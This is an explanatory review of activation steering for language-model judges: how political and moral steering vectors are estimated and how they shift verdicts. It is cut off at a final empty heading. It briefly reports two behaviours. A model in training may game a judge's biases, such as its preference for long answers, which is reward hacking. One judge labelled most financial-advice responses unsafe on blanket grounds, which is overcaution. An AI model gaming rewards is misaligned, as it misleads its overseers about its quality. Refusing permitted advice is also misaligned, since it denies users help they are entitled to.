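# Activation steering toward political or value perspectives in language-model judges

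## Judges, assigned perspectives and activation steering

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to evaluate texts written by people or other models. Companies and researchers use these judges to grade essays, compare chatbots and flag harmful content, mostly because human evaluators are slow and expensive. Sometimes they want the judge to evaluate from a particular political or value standpoint, for instance to rate a policy argument as a conservative reader would. They usually do this by describing the standpoint in the prompt. Activation steering instead adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal computations while it runs, leaving the prompt unchanged. Researchers have steered models to write like liberals or conservatives and, in separate work, to grade more harshly or leniently. Most studies cover either political writing or judging, but not both, so it matters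 which one a finding concerns.

Language-model judges give verdicts as scores, choices or labels. In *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026), models scored short school answers on scales of 0–2 or 0–3 points. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reprints an influential prompt for choosing between two texts. It tells the model to act as an impartial judge, compare two answers to the same question, explain itself briefly and finish with a code for the first answer, the second or a tie. To get labels, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) asked six models yes-or-no questions about a chatbot's responses, including whether the response was safe, was helpful and carried warnings.

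Developers also train other models on these verdicts. In the older procedure that Lambert describes, a judge compares pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model on the resulting dataset of preferences. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a reward model as typically a language model that outputs a single score for a response instead of text. In a newer procedure, the judge checks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that one prompt, and its score is the reward. Either way, the model in training produces answers, each answer receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with above-average rewards more probable.

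Model judges are attractive because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more, while one from a model costs less than a cent. But human data are noisy and low in bias, while data from a judge have little noise and a lot of bias. Noise tends to average out over thousands of training updates, but a steady bias does not. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that a model in training may learn to exploit the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, without improving. A political lean in the judge could presumably spread to the model in the same way.

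### Why assign a perspective

Many verdicts have no single right answer, and judges that disagree on them may still agree about the responses' attributes. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected about 50,000 pairs of responses and asked 21 judges which response was better overall and which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. Two judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, a figure that excludes two of the 21 judges because their attribute verdicts depended heavily on the order of presentation. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, but all 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer found it more insightful. Seven human raters showed the same pattern on a small set of disputed cases.

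Judges often see the same qualities in a text but weigh them differently. An assigned perspective might therefore change how much weight a judge gives to tradition relative to equality, for example, without changing how it reads the text. This distinction is probably too simple for politics, because political opponents often dispute the facts as well as their importance. Even in the study by Cao and colleagues, which did not examine political perspectives, agreement on factual accuracy fell to 64.2% when judges chose different winners.

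If human evaluators disagree along group lines, one verdict cannot represent them all. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for serving people with differing values, cautions against using a single judge as the final arbiter, because one score hides systematic disagreement and repeats the mistake of treating the majority's answer as correct. Using a separate judge for each perspective would keep the disagreement visible.

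Assigned perspectives could also be used to build a panel of judges from one model. This would, at least in principle, vary the standpoint while keeping the model's other habits fixed. When a panel consists of different models, they disagree for reasons nobody chose. The six judges used by Vishnubhotla and colleagues agreed no better than chance on whether responses in areas such as financial advice and automated decisions were safe. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled most of these responses unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give such advice at all.

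The remaining reason is to offset a lean that the judge already has. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, report a small test of such leans. Their benchmark puts models through political role-play, and three judges (Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked to span the political range of the models they had tried) rate each response on ten traits from 0 to 20. Five traits count as liberal and five as conservative. A weighted sum gives a position from −100, fully right, to +100, fully left. To check the judges, the two researchers submitted three control texts:

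| Control text | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly left-leaning | +50.1 | 7.76 |
| Balanced | +15.5 | 1.59 |
| Clearly right-leaning | −62.3 | 10.57 |

The judges easily separated the three texts and placed the balanced one left of centre. Khetan and Khetan conclude that current judges do not treat political neutrality as the exact middle of the scale.

The scoring rule may explain much of that. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts as a liberal trait with a weight of 0.875, and "moral certainty" as a conservative one with a weight of 1. A balanced text will tend to score high on the first and low on the second, regardless of its politics. The benchmark subtracts 10 from each rating and applies the weights, so if a judge gives the text 18 for pragmatism and 4 for certainty, pragmatism adds 8 × 0.875 = 7 points to the left and the lack of certainty adds another 6. These ratings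 are invented but ordinary, and they produce 13 of the 15.5 points. With only one text of each kind, the test also can't show whether the judges exaggerated the right-leaning text's slant or whether that text was simply further from the centre. The test is decent evidence that judges can recognise political slant, but weak evidence about how slanted the judges themselves are.

It also measures how judges describe a text rather than which texts they favour. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research that comes closer to measuring favour, which found that models tend to rate left-leaning news outlets as more credible and more objective than right-leaning ones. A lean in one task may not carry over to another. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss voting questionnaire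 and found the familiar lean to the left. On 48 real Swiss referenda, however, nine leading models looked centrist, and two of them voted no on 83–94% of proposals, progressive and conservative alike. Those models were answering questions, not judging texts, but the same caution applies to judges. Anyone who wants to cancel a judge's lean should measure it on the task the judge will do, because otherwise the correction may introduce a lean that was not there.

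### Three ways to assign one

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, group methods for controlling a model by where they intervene. The three places relevant here are the prompt, the model's weights (the parameters that training sets) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text).

A persona prompt is a written instruction to answer as a certain kind of person or from a certain standpoint. It needs no data and works with any model that accepts text, including closed commercial ones. However, Wu and Henriksson note from earlier research that results shift with the prompt's wording, structure and order. A prompt also leaves the model to decide what the instruction implies. Cao and colleagues tested a related method, a rubric that named the six attributes most important to a target standard. On one judge, Qwen3.5-4B,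 the rubric brought the verdicts closer to the target, but the attribute weights that best explained those verdicts moved further from it.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on example verdicts from the desired perspective. It often needs many labelled examples. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned four judges on 256 labels per data source, agreement with the target labels changed by between −2.1 and +1.9 percentage points. With the full training set, three quarters of their 50,000 pairs, it rose by 1.6 to 9.2 points. They also left the model unchanged and refitted only the weights that combine its attribute verdicts into a decision. With 256 labels per source, this raised agreement by 1.7 to 4.1 points, but it required asking the judge 87 separate questions about every pair, each in both orders. For a perspective whose holders are few or hard to recruit, the number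 of available labels could determine which method to use.

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations as it generates text, without changing the prompt or the weights. Researchers compute this steering vector from examples that contrast the desired property with its opposite. A few examples can be enough. Turner and colleagues used one pair of words, subtracting a model's activations on "Hate" from its activations on "Love". Adding the difference during generation made the text warmer. Steering toward a political perspective takes more examples, and the result depends on how researchers estimate the vector.

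Steering requires access to the model's internals. Commercial services normally return text but not activations, so outside researchers work with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) tests personality steering on Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Wu and Henriksson steered graders built on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. These are small models by the standards of late 2026. A company could steer its own larger models, but most of the published evidence comes from models that few people would choose as their best judge.

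### Layers, directions and the steering equation

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct along a partisan direction. That model has 32 layers, and the list at each token position holds 4,096 numbers.

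A layer revises a list by adding to it. If r stands for the list at one position, then, leaving out some technical steps:

new r = old r + output of the attention heads + output of a feedforward network

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An attention head is a small component that brings in information from other positions in the text. When a judge has read two essays and is about to write its verdict, attention heads carry information about the essays to that position. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, 1,024 in all. The feedforward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model compares the final r with a stored vector for every possible next token, and the better the match, the more probable the token. For a judge, the token that matters may be "A", "B" or "7".

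A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. Most steering relies on the assumption that a model represents many high-level properties along such lines. If so, one can tell roughly how liberal or conservative a passage is from how far its activation lies along the right line. Kim and colleagues adopt a testable version of this assumption, which is that a simple linear formula should predict the property from the activations about as well as a more flexible one does.

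Steering moves the activation along the line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength and h′ is what the next layer receives. Two dimensions are enough to see what happens. Let h = (3, 4), and let v = (0.6, −0.8), a vector of length 1 that points from liberal to conservative. To find where h lies along v, multiply the matching numbers and add them up: 3 × 0.6 + 4 × (−0.8) = −1.4. If zero marks the middle, the activation sits on the liberal side. Now steer with α = 2:

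h′ = (3 + 2 × 0.6, 4 − 2 × 0.8) = (4.2, 2.4)

The position along v is now 4.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = +0.6, on the conservative side. It has moved by exactly 2, the value of α. With α = −2 it would have moved as far the other way, to −3.4. Along the direction (0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to v, the activation measured 4.8 before steering and still measures 4.8 afterwards. The method is appealing because, at the point of intervention, it changes the activation only along v. This guarantee is only geometrical, so if v also points partly towards "angry" or "careless", steering moves those too, and later layers can mix the change with anything else.

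The strength of steering depends on the lengths of v and h as well as on α, so studies can't be compared by α alone. In the example, h has length 5, so the push of 2 is 40% of its length. Tam used pushes of 15–30% of the activation's length. Wu and Henriksson set α to 2 for every model but did not rescale their vectors to a standard length, so the same α could produce a weak push in one model and a strong one in another.

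Researchers must also choose where to add the vector. Tam chose layer 18 of 32 as a compromise, because the partisan signal had only begun to stabilise around layer 14 and a change at the last layer would leave no later layers to process it. Wu and Henriksson also steered near the midpoint of each model. Both studies added their vectors to the residual stream. Kim and colleagues and *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) instead changed the outputs of selected attention heads, which reach the residual stream when the layer adds them together.

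### Consistency, fidelity and discrimination

Suppose a judge assigned a conservative perspective gives ten essays on immigration 7 out of 10 each, and rewording the instruction or shuffling the essays doesn't change the scores. The scores are consistent but useless. The judge lacks discrimination, because its scores don't separate careful essays from careless ones, and it lacks fidelity, because real conservative readers would not have given all ten the same score. A judge can also have discrimination without fidelity if it separates careful essays from careless ones very well but ranks them as a liberal reader would.

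Real judges sometimes behave like this one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had each judge label the same responses in English and in five translations. On the advice and decision-making responses, GPT-4o-mini's safety labels matched across the languages in 100% of cases and Command-A's in 98.7%. But both judges gave nearly every response the same label, which produces high agreement whatever the responses contain. Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to the steering strength, corrects for this by scoring perfect agreement as 1 and the agreement expected by chance as 0. Command-A scored 0.09, and no value could be computed for GPT-4o-mini. A steering vector strong enough to push every verdict the same way would produce the same kind of agreement, which would look like a success in a study that reported only the raw percentage.

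A judge's measured fidelity depends on whom it is compared with. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a statistical test of whether a judge can stand in for human annotators, simulates a larger and a smaller group with different correct answers for each item. A model that follows the smaller group rarely passes when the larger one dominates the pool, so a faithful judge of a minority perspective looks like a bad judge. Comparing the judge with people who hold that perspective addresses this, much as *Whose Gold?* (2026) measures judges against each population of annotators separately. Those people must still agree with one another to some extent. *AltRA-Test* recommends using its test only when agreement between the humans is at least 0.2, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In its simulations, a model answering at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1. People who share a party label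 may not reach 0.2 on some political questions.

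## Finding a direction for a political or value perspective

Steering a judge toward a perspective requires a vector that represents that perspective and can be added to the judge's activations. The numbers in an activation are not labeled, so researchers estimate the vector from examples. They mostly use one of three methods: fitting a formula that predicts known ideology scores from activations, subtracting the average activation on one side's texts from the average on the other's, or instructing the model to act out a trait and its opposite. The choice affects how faithfully the vector represents the perspective, because the first method can base "conservative" on voting records, while the last bases it on how a language model portrays it. The political studies below steered models that wrote text or answered questionnaires, not judges.

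### Fitting a probe to ideology scores

The first method requires people whose political positions already have numerical scores. Kim and colleagues used 552 members of the US Congress that sat from 2019 to 2021, early enough for the models' training data to include it. The lawmakers' scores came from DW-NOMINATE, the standard measure, which estimates positions from votes on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

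For each name, the researchers asked a model to generate a statement by that politician and supplied the start of the answer: "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the output of every attention head on this prompt. To each head they then fitted a probe, a simple model that reads a property off activations, using ridge regression:

choose θ to minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ · xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

Here xᵢ is the head's activation for lawmaker i, yᵢ is that lawmaker's score, and θ is a list of coefficients, one for each number in the activation. The product θ · xᵢ is the predicted score. The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large coefficients. Each head outputs 128 numbers and each probe had only 276 lawmakers to learn from, so without the second term the probe could easily fit chance patterns in the sample. The fitted θ is also a direction, and moving an activation along it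 raises the predicted score.

The best head in Llama-2-7b-chat ranked the lawmakers held back for testing with a correlation of 0.854, where 1 means exactly the right order. The best head reached 0.846 in Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.861 in Vicuna-7b. Many heads in the middle layers reached about 0.8, and averaging the 32 best heads gave 0.86 to 0.89.

However, a probe can score well largely by identifying each lawmaker's party. If the two parties are equal in size and don't overlap on the scale, which is roughly true of recent Congresses, a probe that identified everyone's party but ordered each party's members at random would score 0.75. Under the same assumptions, if the best Llama probe got every party right, its score of 0.854 implies a correlation of only about 0.4 within each party. The order within a party matters for a judge because it separates a moderate conservative from a hardliner.

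Two checks tested whether the representation is linear. Small neural networks, which can fit curves, predicted the scores about as well as the linear probes did (0.855, 0.838 and 0.872). The researchers also distorted the scores to see whether a probe could fit any set of values. The correlation fell to about 0.15 when they shuffled the scores randomly and to about 0.5 when they applied a wave-shaped function. Cubing the scores, which keeps their order but changes their spacing, left the rank correlation near 0.84 but lowered the share of variance explained from about 0.8 to 0.6. The activations therefore seem to reflect the spacing of the original scale as well as its order.

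The probes might still have learned only which names go with which scores, since DW-NOMINATE scores are probably in the models' training data. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts naming 400 US news outlets. The probes' predictions correlated with slant ratings from Ad Fontes Media at 0.798 for Llama, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. Ad Fontes scores articles with panels of one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst. This is better evidence of a general left–right direction than the lawmaker results, because news outlets aren't divided into two parties with an empty middle.

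To steer, the researchers added each head's θ back to its output at every word the model generated:

x′ = x + α σ θ

The factor σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations, so heads with larger outputs get a larger push. A positive α steers the model toward conservative views and a negative α toward liberal ones. They generated 1,134 short essays on nine issues, including abortion, gun control and climate change, while varying the model, the strength and the number of heads. GPT-4o rated each essay's slant on a seven-point scale. On 21 of the essays, its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten human raters, drawn from both parties and from independents (intraclass correlation of 0.91).

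With at least 64 heads steered, the correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.607 for Llama, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna, so steering strength explained less than half of the variation in slant in each model. Steering shifted slant in the intended direction on every issue, most strongly on immigration and abortion and only weakly on free speech and trust in science. Beyond a strength of 30 in either direction, GPT-4o rated fewer than 40% of the texts as coherent.

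Some of the essays suggest how the vector affected Llama's arguments. Steered right at strength 20, Llama wrote that everyone should be able to marry a person of their choice regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. Steering had added a conservative position without removing the liberal one. Steering worked better in an essay on a 2024 nuclear energy law. Steered left, the model supported the law because it would benefit the climate and marginalised communities. Steered right, it supported the same law because the United States should not depend on Russia and China for energy. The law postdates the model's training data, so the model could not have repeated partisan reactions to it. If steering had a similar effect on a judge, the judge could give a text the same score from two opposed perspectives, but for different reasons.

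All three are small models from 2023, so the study alone cannot show that current models represent politics in the same way.

### Subtracting one average from another

The second recipe needs only two piles of text, one for each side. Researchers run the model on all of them, average the activations within each pile and subtract:

v = (average activation on pile A) − (average activation on pile B)

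Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", which is the smallest possible case, with one text on each side. With thousands of texts, topic and wording should average out, provided they don't differ systematically between the two sets. The method involves no fitting and goes by several names, including difference of means, centre of mass and contrastive activation addition.

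In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov and colleagues used this method on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts. They trained probes to find the attention heads whose activations best distinguished the liberal texts from the conservative ones (the best probe was 90% accurate). They then computed a mean difference for each of the top 256 heads, a quarter of the total, and steered with those differences. They tested the steered model on the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements to agree or disagree with. The model's position moved toward the intended side under all eleven instruction wordings they tried.

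They also applied the English vectors to the questionnaire in four other languages. The answers shifted there too, but the model often stopped giving usable ones. At strength 25, the average number of refused or irrelevant answers was:

| Language | Unsteered | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
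| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

The liberal shift in Turkish is therefore based on less than half of the questionnaire. The damage also depends on the steering direction, since Turkish fails when steered left and Romanian when steered right. The political direction seems to carry over between languages to some extent, but anyone steering a multilingual judge would have to check every language in both directions. Gurgurov and colleagues measured the default leanings of seven models but steered only this one.

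### Acting out a trait and its opposite

Labelled texts are not always available, especially for unusual perspectives. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues introduced a third method that starts from only a trait's name and a short description. As Lambert describes it, a strong language model writes pairs of instructions, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The model to be steered then answers questions under both instructions.

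To find a direction for a conservative perspective, one might instruct the model to answer as a committed conservative or as a committed liberal, and ask it questions such as whether a city should raise its minimum wage. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which applies the recipe to a small Llama model, uses five pairs of instructions and collects 400 answers per trait. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) also uses five pairs for each of its 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic", but collects 2,400 answers of each kind.

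Models don't always follow such instructions, so the next step is to filter the answers. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. *Neural Transparency* keeps answers above 50 from the instructions that encourage the trait and answers below 50 from those that discourage it. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps a pair only if both of its answers pass. Wu and Henriksson, who used 20 questions per trait, also required a score of at least 50 for coherence. The filter could matter a good deal for political perspectives, because a chat model told to be partisan may decline, and without a filter the vector would then partly represent refusal.

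For each answer that survives, the researchers average the activations over all its tokens, which gives one list of numbers per answer. If S⁺ is the set of answers that show the trait and S⁻ the set that show its opposite, the persona vector at a given layer is:

v = (average over S⁺) − (average over S⁻)

Researchers can compute this direction at every layer and keep the one where steering has the strongest effect. The formula is the same as in the second recipe, but the model now writes the examples itself. The resulting direction therefore reflects the model's own representation of a conservative, filtered through a second model's. The procedure does not correct a stereotype that both models share, whereas Kim and colleagues' probes at least had to match real voting records.

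The recipes also differ in what the model is doing when researchers record its activations. In Chen and colleagues' recipe, it is speaking as a conservative. In Kim and colleagues' prompts, it is about to speak as a particular lawmaker, and in Gurgurov and colleagues' work, it is reading texts by others. A direction found by reading might represent "this text is conservative" more than "evaluate this as a conservative would". Adding such a direction to a judge could make it treat a neutral essay as right-wing, rather than evaluate the essay from a conservative perspective. None of these political studies tests which of the two its vector represents.

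### One left–right axis or several

All of the political vectors so far assume a single line from liberal to conservative. But a libertarian who wants low taxes and legal abortion is on the right on one question and on the left on the other. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, split the line into four, each with a left and a right end:

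| Dimension | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

In one study, GPT-4o wrote statements from both ends of the relevant dimension about each of 970 news headlines. The study then compared three ways of finding a direction in eight open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters: the mean difference, a trained probe, and the first principal component, which is the line along which the differences between paired left and right statements vary most.

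In an early layer of Llama3-8B (layer 8), the direction for economic equality, a left-wing position, pointed almost the same way as the one for civil authority, a right-wing position. Their cosine similarity was 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. By layer 28 it had fallen to −0.17. The method is the same at both layers, so the change must come from the model, although Hu and colleagues credit their method with separating the two concepts. The 0.85 also comes from the principal-component directions, which were the worst of the three for distinguishing left from right. In several models they did hardly better than chance, so some of the apparent overlap may be noise from a poor estimate.

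The second finding is more useful for choosing a vector. A probe trained only on left against right was accurate on statements like its training data but less accurate on questionnaire items and other texts from elsewhere, while probes for separate dimensions stayed accurate. Training on one broad label apparently teaches a probe some features that go with left and right only in the training texts. A judge steered along a single axis could therefore bring a view on civil authority into its evaluation of an argument about taxes. For a narrow task, a vector built from the same kind of question is probably better.

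### Moral values

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies moral rather than political values. It uses a theory from psychology that divides morality into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The study is much broader than the political ones, covering 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half are base models and half are instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow instructions.

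For each moral foundation, they collected about 200 short scenarios, and for contrast they used scenarios that break a social convention without being immoral. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets, scaled to length 1. They then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations while the model filled in a standard moral foundations questionnaire, at strengths of up to 20% of the activation's usual length.

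In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the questionnaire score rose almost linearly with steering strength. For each combination, Yu and colleagues chose the layer with the steepest response among those that had already passed their linearity test. The count therefore shows that nearly every model has at least one such layer, not that a typical layer behaves this way. This is still useful because steering a model requires only one good layer. The vectors came from scenarios the model had read, and they changed what it endorsed, which offers some reassurance about directions found by reading. However, answering a questionnaire is not the same as judging someone else's text.

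Some values were much harder to move than others. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same push changed the score for authority by less than a fifth as much as the score for care, and loyalty also responded weakly. Moral psychologists associate authority and loyalty with conservatism, so a conservative perspective might need a harder push than a liberal one in this model. Instruction tuning multiplied the response about threefold in Llama-3.1-8B and twentyfold in Mistral-7B, but cut it by a factor of two to four in the Qwen models. Results from a base model are therefore a poor guide to the instruction-tuned version that someone would use as a judge.

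To test whether a moral vector would also shift answers on other scales, the researchers built a new vector from the difference between care and authority. Steering toward care should raise values such as benevolence and universalism on the Schwartz questionnaire, a common measure of basic values, and lower tradition and conformity. The answers moved in the predicted direction in 76% of 84 cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The effect is probably real, although the 84 cases are not independent because some outcomes are composites of others.

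The moral vectors transferred poorly to political ideology. The models placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, and steering toward care should have made them more liberal. Only 4 of the 14 became more liberal, fewer than expected by chance. Yu and colleagues nonetheless describe the transfer to ideology as a success in their main text. In their detailed results, they attribute the weak result to the noise of a single question and to training that discourages models from stating political views. The second explanation has some support, since three of the seven base models became more liberal, compared with one of the seven instruction-tuned models. But the other four base models had no such training and still became more conservative. On this evidence, a moral vector can assign a moral emphasis, but it would be a mistake to use one to represent a political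 perspective.

### Reading a property and controlling it

A direction that predicts ideology well may not be effective for steering a model. Kim and colleagues steered along whichever direction predicted ideology best, and *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) likewise uses the weights of a trained probe as steering vectors for two other 7-billion-parameter models.

A direction that predicts ideology may fail to steer it, partly because of the layers where it is applied. In Llama-2-7b-chat, attention heads in the last third of the layers also track ideology, but changing them apparently comes too late to affect the content. When Kim and colleagues steered heads in layers 1 to 21, steering strength correlated with the slant of the output at 0.540, compared with −0.022 for layers 22 to 32. Hu and colleagues saw a related problem in Mistral-7B when they steered it toward the right and asked whether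 raising taxes on the rich has a positive or negative social impact. In the steered layers, "negative" became the likely answer, so a probe there would have indicated that the steering had worked. In the last two layers, however, "subject", the beginning of a reply that the question is subjective, became more likely.

Even within one layer, a direction that works well as a probe can also have side effects when used to steer. Suppose the first number in an activation rises with both how conservative and how formal a text is, while the second rises only with formality. If liberal and conservative texts are equally formal on average, their average activations differ only in the first number, so the mean difference points along (1, 0). This direction makes a poor probe because a formal liberal text can score the same as a casual conservative one. A better probe uses the direction (1, −1), which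 subtracts the second number from the first to cancel formality and leave only politics. But adding (1, −1) to an activation to steer the model also lowers the second number, which makes the text less formal as well as more conservative.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how much this matters. They used a formula that runs smoothly from one kind of direction to the other:

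w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is a matrix describing how activations vary among texts on the same side, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation and gives something like the best probe, while a very large λ gives the mean difference. In the example, if formality has a variance of 1, the direction is close to (1, −1) when λ is near zero, (2, −1) when λ is 1, and close to (1, 0) when λ is very large.

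The two researchers compared these directions in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For a fair comparison, they set the strength of each push so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. The best probe was never the best direction for steering. Steering always worked better with a direction closer to the mean difference, and this held in 59 of 60 combinations when they varied the layer.

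How well the probe steered the model depended on the property. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's answers only 21–64% as far as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the probe did about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two did 27–56% better. Much of the in-between direction's advantage disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker built the directions from the same kind of text they steered on.

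They did not test politics, and it is hard to guess whether politics would behave more like truthfulness or like sentiment. At the layer where Tam steered, a trained probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets much better than the mean difference did, with an AUC of 0.945 against 0.715. (The AUC is the chance that a random Republican tweet scores above a random Democratic one.) Steering along the probe direction still changed what the model wrote, so a good probe can work as a steering vector, though it may cause more side effects than the mean difference for the same political shift.

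Kim and colleagues might have steered more effectively with a larger penalty λ in their ridge regression. This λ has much the same role as the one in Sadeghi and Becker's formula. As it increases, the probe gets closer to a weighted difference between conservative and liberal activations. Kim and colleagues chose the value that gave the best predictions. If the result for truthfulness carries over to politics, a larger value would have improved steering but made the predictions less accurate. In any case, the sensible way to choose a vector for a judge is by its measured effect on verdicts, with the side effects held equal.

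### What a contrast of extremes leaves out

Most of these methods compare the two ends of a scale by subtracting one from the other. This removes anything the two ends have in common, as well as anything distinctive about the middle.

Some evidence suggests that models represent centrist texts as more than a midpoint between left and right. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) examines how Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B represent left, centre and right texts about globalisation and the economy. The three groups fall roughly in order along one direction, but the centre texts also form a dense band at right angles to it, which the paper interprets as uncertainty near the midpoint. If left texts averaged (−3, 0), right texts (3, 0) and centre texts (0, 2), the vector from left to right would be (6, 0). Adding half of it to a typical left text would give (0, 0), which is halfway between left and right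 but not where the centre texts are. No steering strength would reach (0, 2), because the vector's second component is zero.

A low steering strength may therefore produce a weak mix of both partisan positions rather than a moderate one, as in the essay that endorsed two incompatible definitions of marriage. Fitting a probe to graded scores, as Kim and colleagues did, at least uses moderate lawmakers as data, but it still places them on the same line as everyone else. The filter in the persona-vector method makes the problem worse. A mildly conservative answer may score 40 out of 100 and be discarded, even if many conservative voters would have given it.

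The choice of examples also determines what else goes into the vector. The views of members of Congress line up with party far more neatly than most voters' do. The vector also picks up habits that differ between the two sides. On gun control and climate change, Kim and colleagues' models wrote much longer essays when steered left than when steered right. If length is part of the direction, a judge steered along it might favour longer or shorter texts regardless of their politics.

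Contrasting conservative texts with centrist ones, or using texts by ordinary voters, might produce a more moderate vector. Neither would help much where political views don't fall along a single axis. Kim and colleagues caution that their approach may not suit less polarised countries, and suggest describing a perspective there as a mixture of several extreme types. A judge meant to evaluate texts from the perspective of a Swiss or Dutch voter might need several vectors.

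## How a steering vector changes a verdict

A steering vector changes a judge's activations, and the rest of the model turns that change into a shift in the probabilities of the possible verdicts. The size of the shift depends on where researchers add the vector, how strongly they apply it, and how close the decision was. A shift doesn't necessarily reflect a perspective, since a vector that makes a judge harsher on every text also changes verdicts. The evidence comes from studies of how judges reach verdicts, studies of how steering works in general, and one study that steered a judge, though not toward a political perspective.

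### From the prompt to the verdict

Suppose a judge has to choose the better of two essays. The prompt contains a rubric, essay A, essay B and an instruction to answer "A" or "B". The model computes the verdict from a single activation, the one at the last position after the last layer, so attention heads must first move information about the essays to that position.

*Beyond Scores* (2026) traced this process in two 32-layer models trained to evaluate texts, Themis (built on Llama-3-8B) and Prometheus (built on Mistral-7B), while they rated summaries. Below layer 15, attention heads compared errors in the text and carried the result to the final position. Feedforward networks in higher layers turned that result into a rating, which settled abruptly at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. A base model of the same size showed the same routing and abrupt settling but no clean division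 into stages, so the boundary at layer 15 may exist only in models trained as judges.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a judge model computes a graded judgment in its deep layers and converts it into the required format, such as stars or a yes or no, only at the end. Copying the internal signal for a five-star rating into a yes-or-no prompt made the positive answer more likely when the two formats were compatible. A steering vector added before the conversion could therefore shift both scores and choices, while one added after it would act on particular answer tokens.

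In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 judges. The probes usually agreed with expert ratings better than the judges' own scores did. The features that separated good summaries from bad ones were few, were mostly in later layers, and differed between criteria. A vector that shifts verdicts on one criterion might therefore leave verdicts on another unchanged.

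Once researchers add a vector, it affects the outcome in two ways. The residual stream carries it forward to the end, and the vector also changes what the later layers add. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, put both effects into one formula for the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into token probabilities:

logits = W · norm(h + αv + R(α))

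Here h is the activation at the steered layer, αv is the push, and R(α) is everything that later layers add, including their response to the push. The function "norm" rescales the sum to a standard size, and W contains a stored vector for each possible next token. Because αv is the same for every text the judge reads, if steering affects a liberal essay differently from a conservative one, nearly all of the difference must come from R(α).

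Most of what is known about R(α) comes from models that generate text. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studied vectors that make models refuse or accept requests, and found that steering mainly changes the information that attention heads carry and hardly changes which tokens they attend to. If judges work the same way, a steered judge attends to much the same passages as before but extracts different information from them.

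### Layer, position and strength

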